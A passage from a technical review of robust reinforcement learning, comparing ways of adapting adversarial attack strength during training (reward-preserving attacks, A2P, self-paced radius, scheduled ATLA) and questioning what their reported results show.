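Agents trained with strengths drawn uniformly between zero and a maximum were more generally robust, but they still scored below the agent trained with α = 0.6, both with and without attacks. In supplementary tests with other attacks, some specialists did slightly better than the adaptive agent at particular strengths but worse without attacks or under stronger ones.

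These comparisons don't establish that adapting to each state caused the improvement. The evenly drawn strengths average half the maximum, while the adaptive method's average about a fifth of the maximum it permits. Frequent mild attacks with an occasional strong one might work just as well even if their strength didn't depend on the state. Training an agent on strengths drawn from the same kind of distribution, but without the critic, would test this. HalfCheetah may also be a poor test of the benefit, because it has no obvious equivalent of the bridge and its episodes don't end when the robot falls.

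The critic has the same problem as β. If the agent has collapsed, its return is equally low at every strength, so every strength satisfies the condition and the program permits the maximum. Starting from a skilled agent avoids this at first. Schott and colleagues warn that a critic that later falls behind the agent could still push attack strength to zero or to the maximum, and the agent could lose its robustness or even its original skill. They therefore keep training the critic throughout.

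### An earlier method for disturbed actions

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* proposed a simpler rule in 2024. Its method, A2P, uses the blended attack of Tessler and colleagues, with ε as the adversary's share of the executed action.

The paper first measured how return depends on a fixed ε. Average return in the training environment generally fell as ε rose from 0 to 0.2, though not with every increase. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, return at 0.2 was much lower than after ordinary training, while return at 0.01 was about the same. Agents trained at 0.2 usually kept a larger share of their return when the experimenters changed the robot's mass. The paper uses "average performance" to mean performance with the adversary present, so the decline may combine a loss of performance from robust training with the direct effect of a stronger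 attack.

A2P starts at ε = 0.1 and changes it according to the distance d between the agent's action and the adversary's. It keeps a moving average of the distance,

d̄ ← m d̄ + (1 − m) d

and raises ε when the latest distance is below the previous average and lowers it when the distance is above. The executed action differs from the intended one by ε times d, so this rule tends to keep the actual disturbance steady. The paper's explanation in words says the opposite, that the attack should weaken when the two actions are close.

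In either direction, the rule doesn't measure return. Schott and colleagues describe A2P as strengthening attacks when the agent performs well and weakening them when training becomes unstable, but the distance between two actions doesn't show which is happening.

In the experiments, SAC agents trained for 1 million steps on Hopper, Walker, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, with five seeds each. During training, A2P came close to ordinary SAC's return on most tasks, while SAC with a fixed ε learned less well. A2P was more robust than either in tests across 121 combinations of mass and friction per robot. It also did better than a version that picked ε at random.

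A test of the averaging weight m on Hopper raises doubts about how much the adaptation helps. With m = 0.5, the best setting, the agent scored 3,043 undisturbed and 2,621 under an attack on its observations. With m = 1.0, it scored 2,972 and 2,566, but at that setting the moving average never leaves its starting value of zero. Every measured distance is then above the average, so the published rule lowers ε until the adversary has no effect. If the code follows that rule, an agent with almost no adversarial training did nearly as well as the best adaptive one.

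### What the methods measure and what they give up

The self-paced radius and reward-preserving attacks do use estimates of return, but they measure how much an attack changes the return, not how high it is.

| Method | What it measures | What it adjusts | Whether it trains for the stated worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-paced radius | Loss of robust return per unit of ε | One ambiguity radius for all states | Only if ε reaches its target |
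| Reward-preserving attacks | Estimated return at each attack strength | Attack strength in each state | No, for any α above zero |
| A2P | Distance between the agent's action and the adversary's | The adversary's share of the executed action | It has no fixed worst case |

A check on nominal return, like the one in Wu and Vorobeychik's curriculum, could stop the self-paced rule from raising ε for a robot that cannot walk, or restrain the reward-preserving adversary until the agent recovers.

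Training against something weaker than the stated worst case isn't necessarily a mistake. Li and colleagues found that BARPO's weaker adversary produced agents with better worst-case returns than ARPO's strongest one, and they measured those returns with learned attackers at the full budget. By contrast, Schott and colleagues' supplementary tests used random disturbances and single-step gradient attacks, with strengths up to 0.2, two-thirds of the maximum they used to set the attacks. A2P's main tests changed the physics rather than attacking the agent's actions.

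Training can also start with weaker attacks on the agent and keep the same final budget. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) does this with ATLA. The adversary always trains at the full budget, while the agent's training episodes use an ε that follows a schedule. In one version, the adversary's network outputs a direction that is multiplied by the current ε, so the same adversary can attack at any strength. The paper describes the schedule as important for the agent's convergence. Zhang and colleagues' original ATLA had no such schedule, and the agents they reported still learned, so the need for one may depend on the other training settings.
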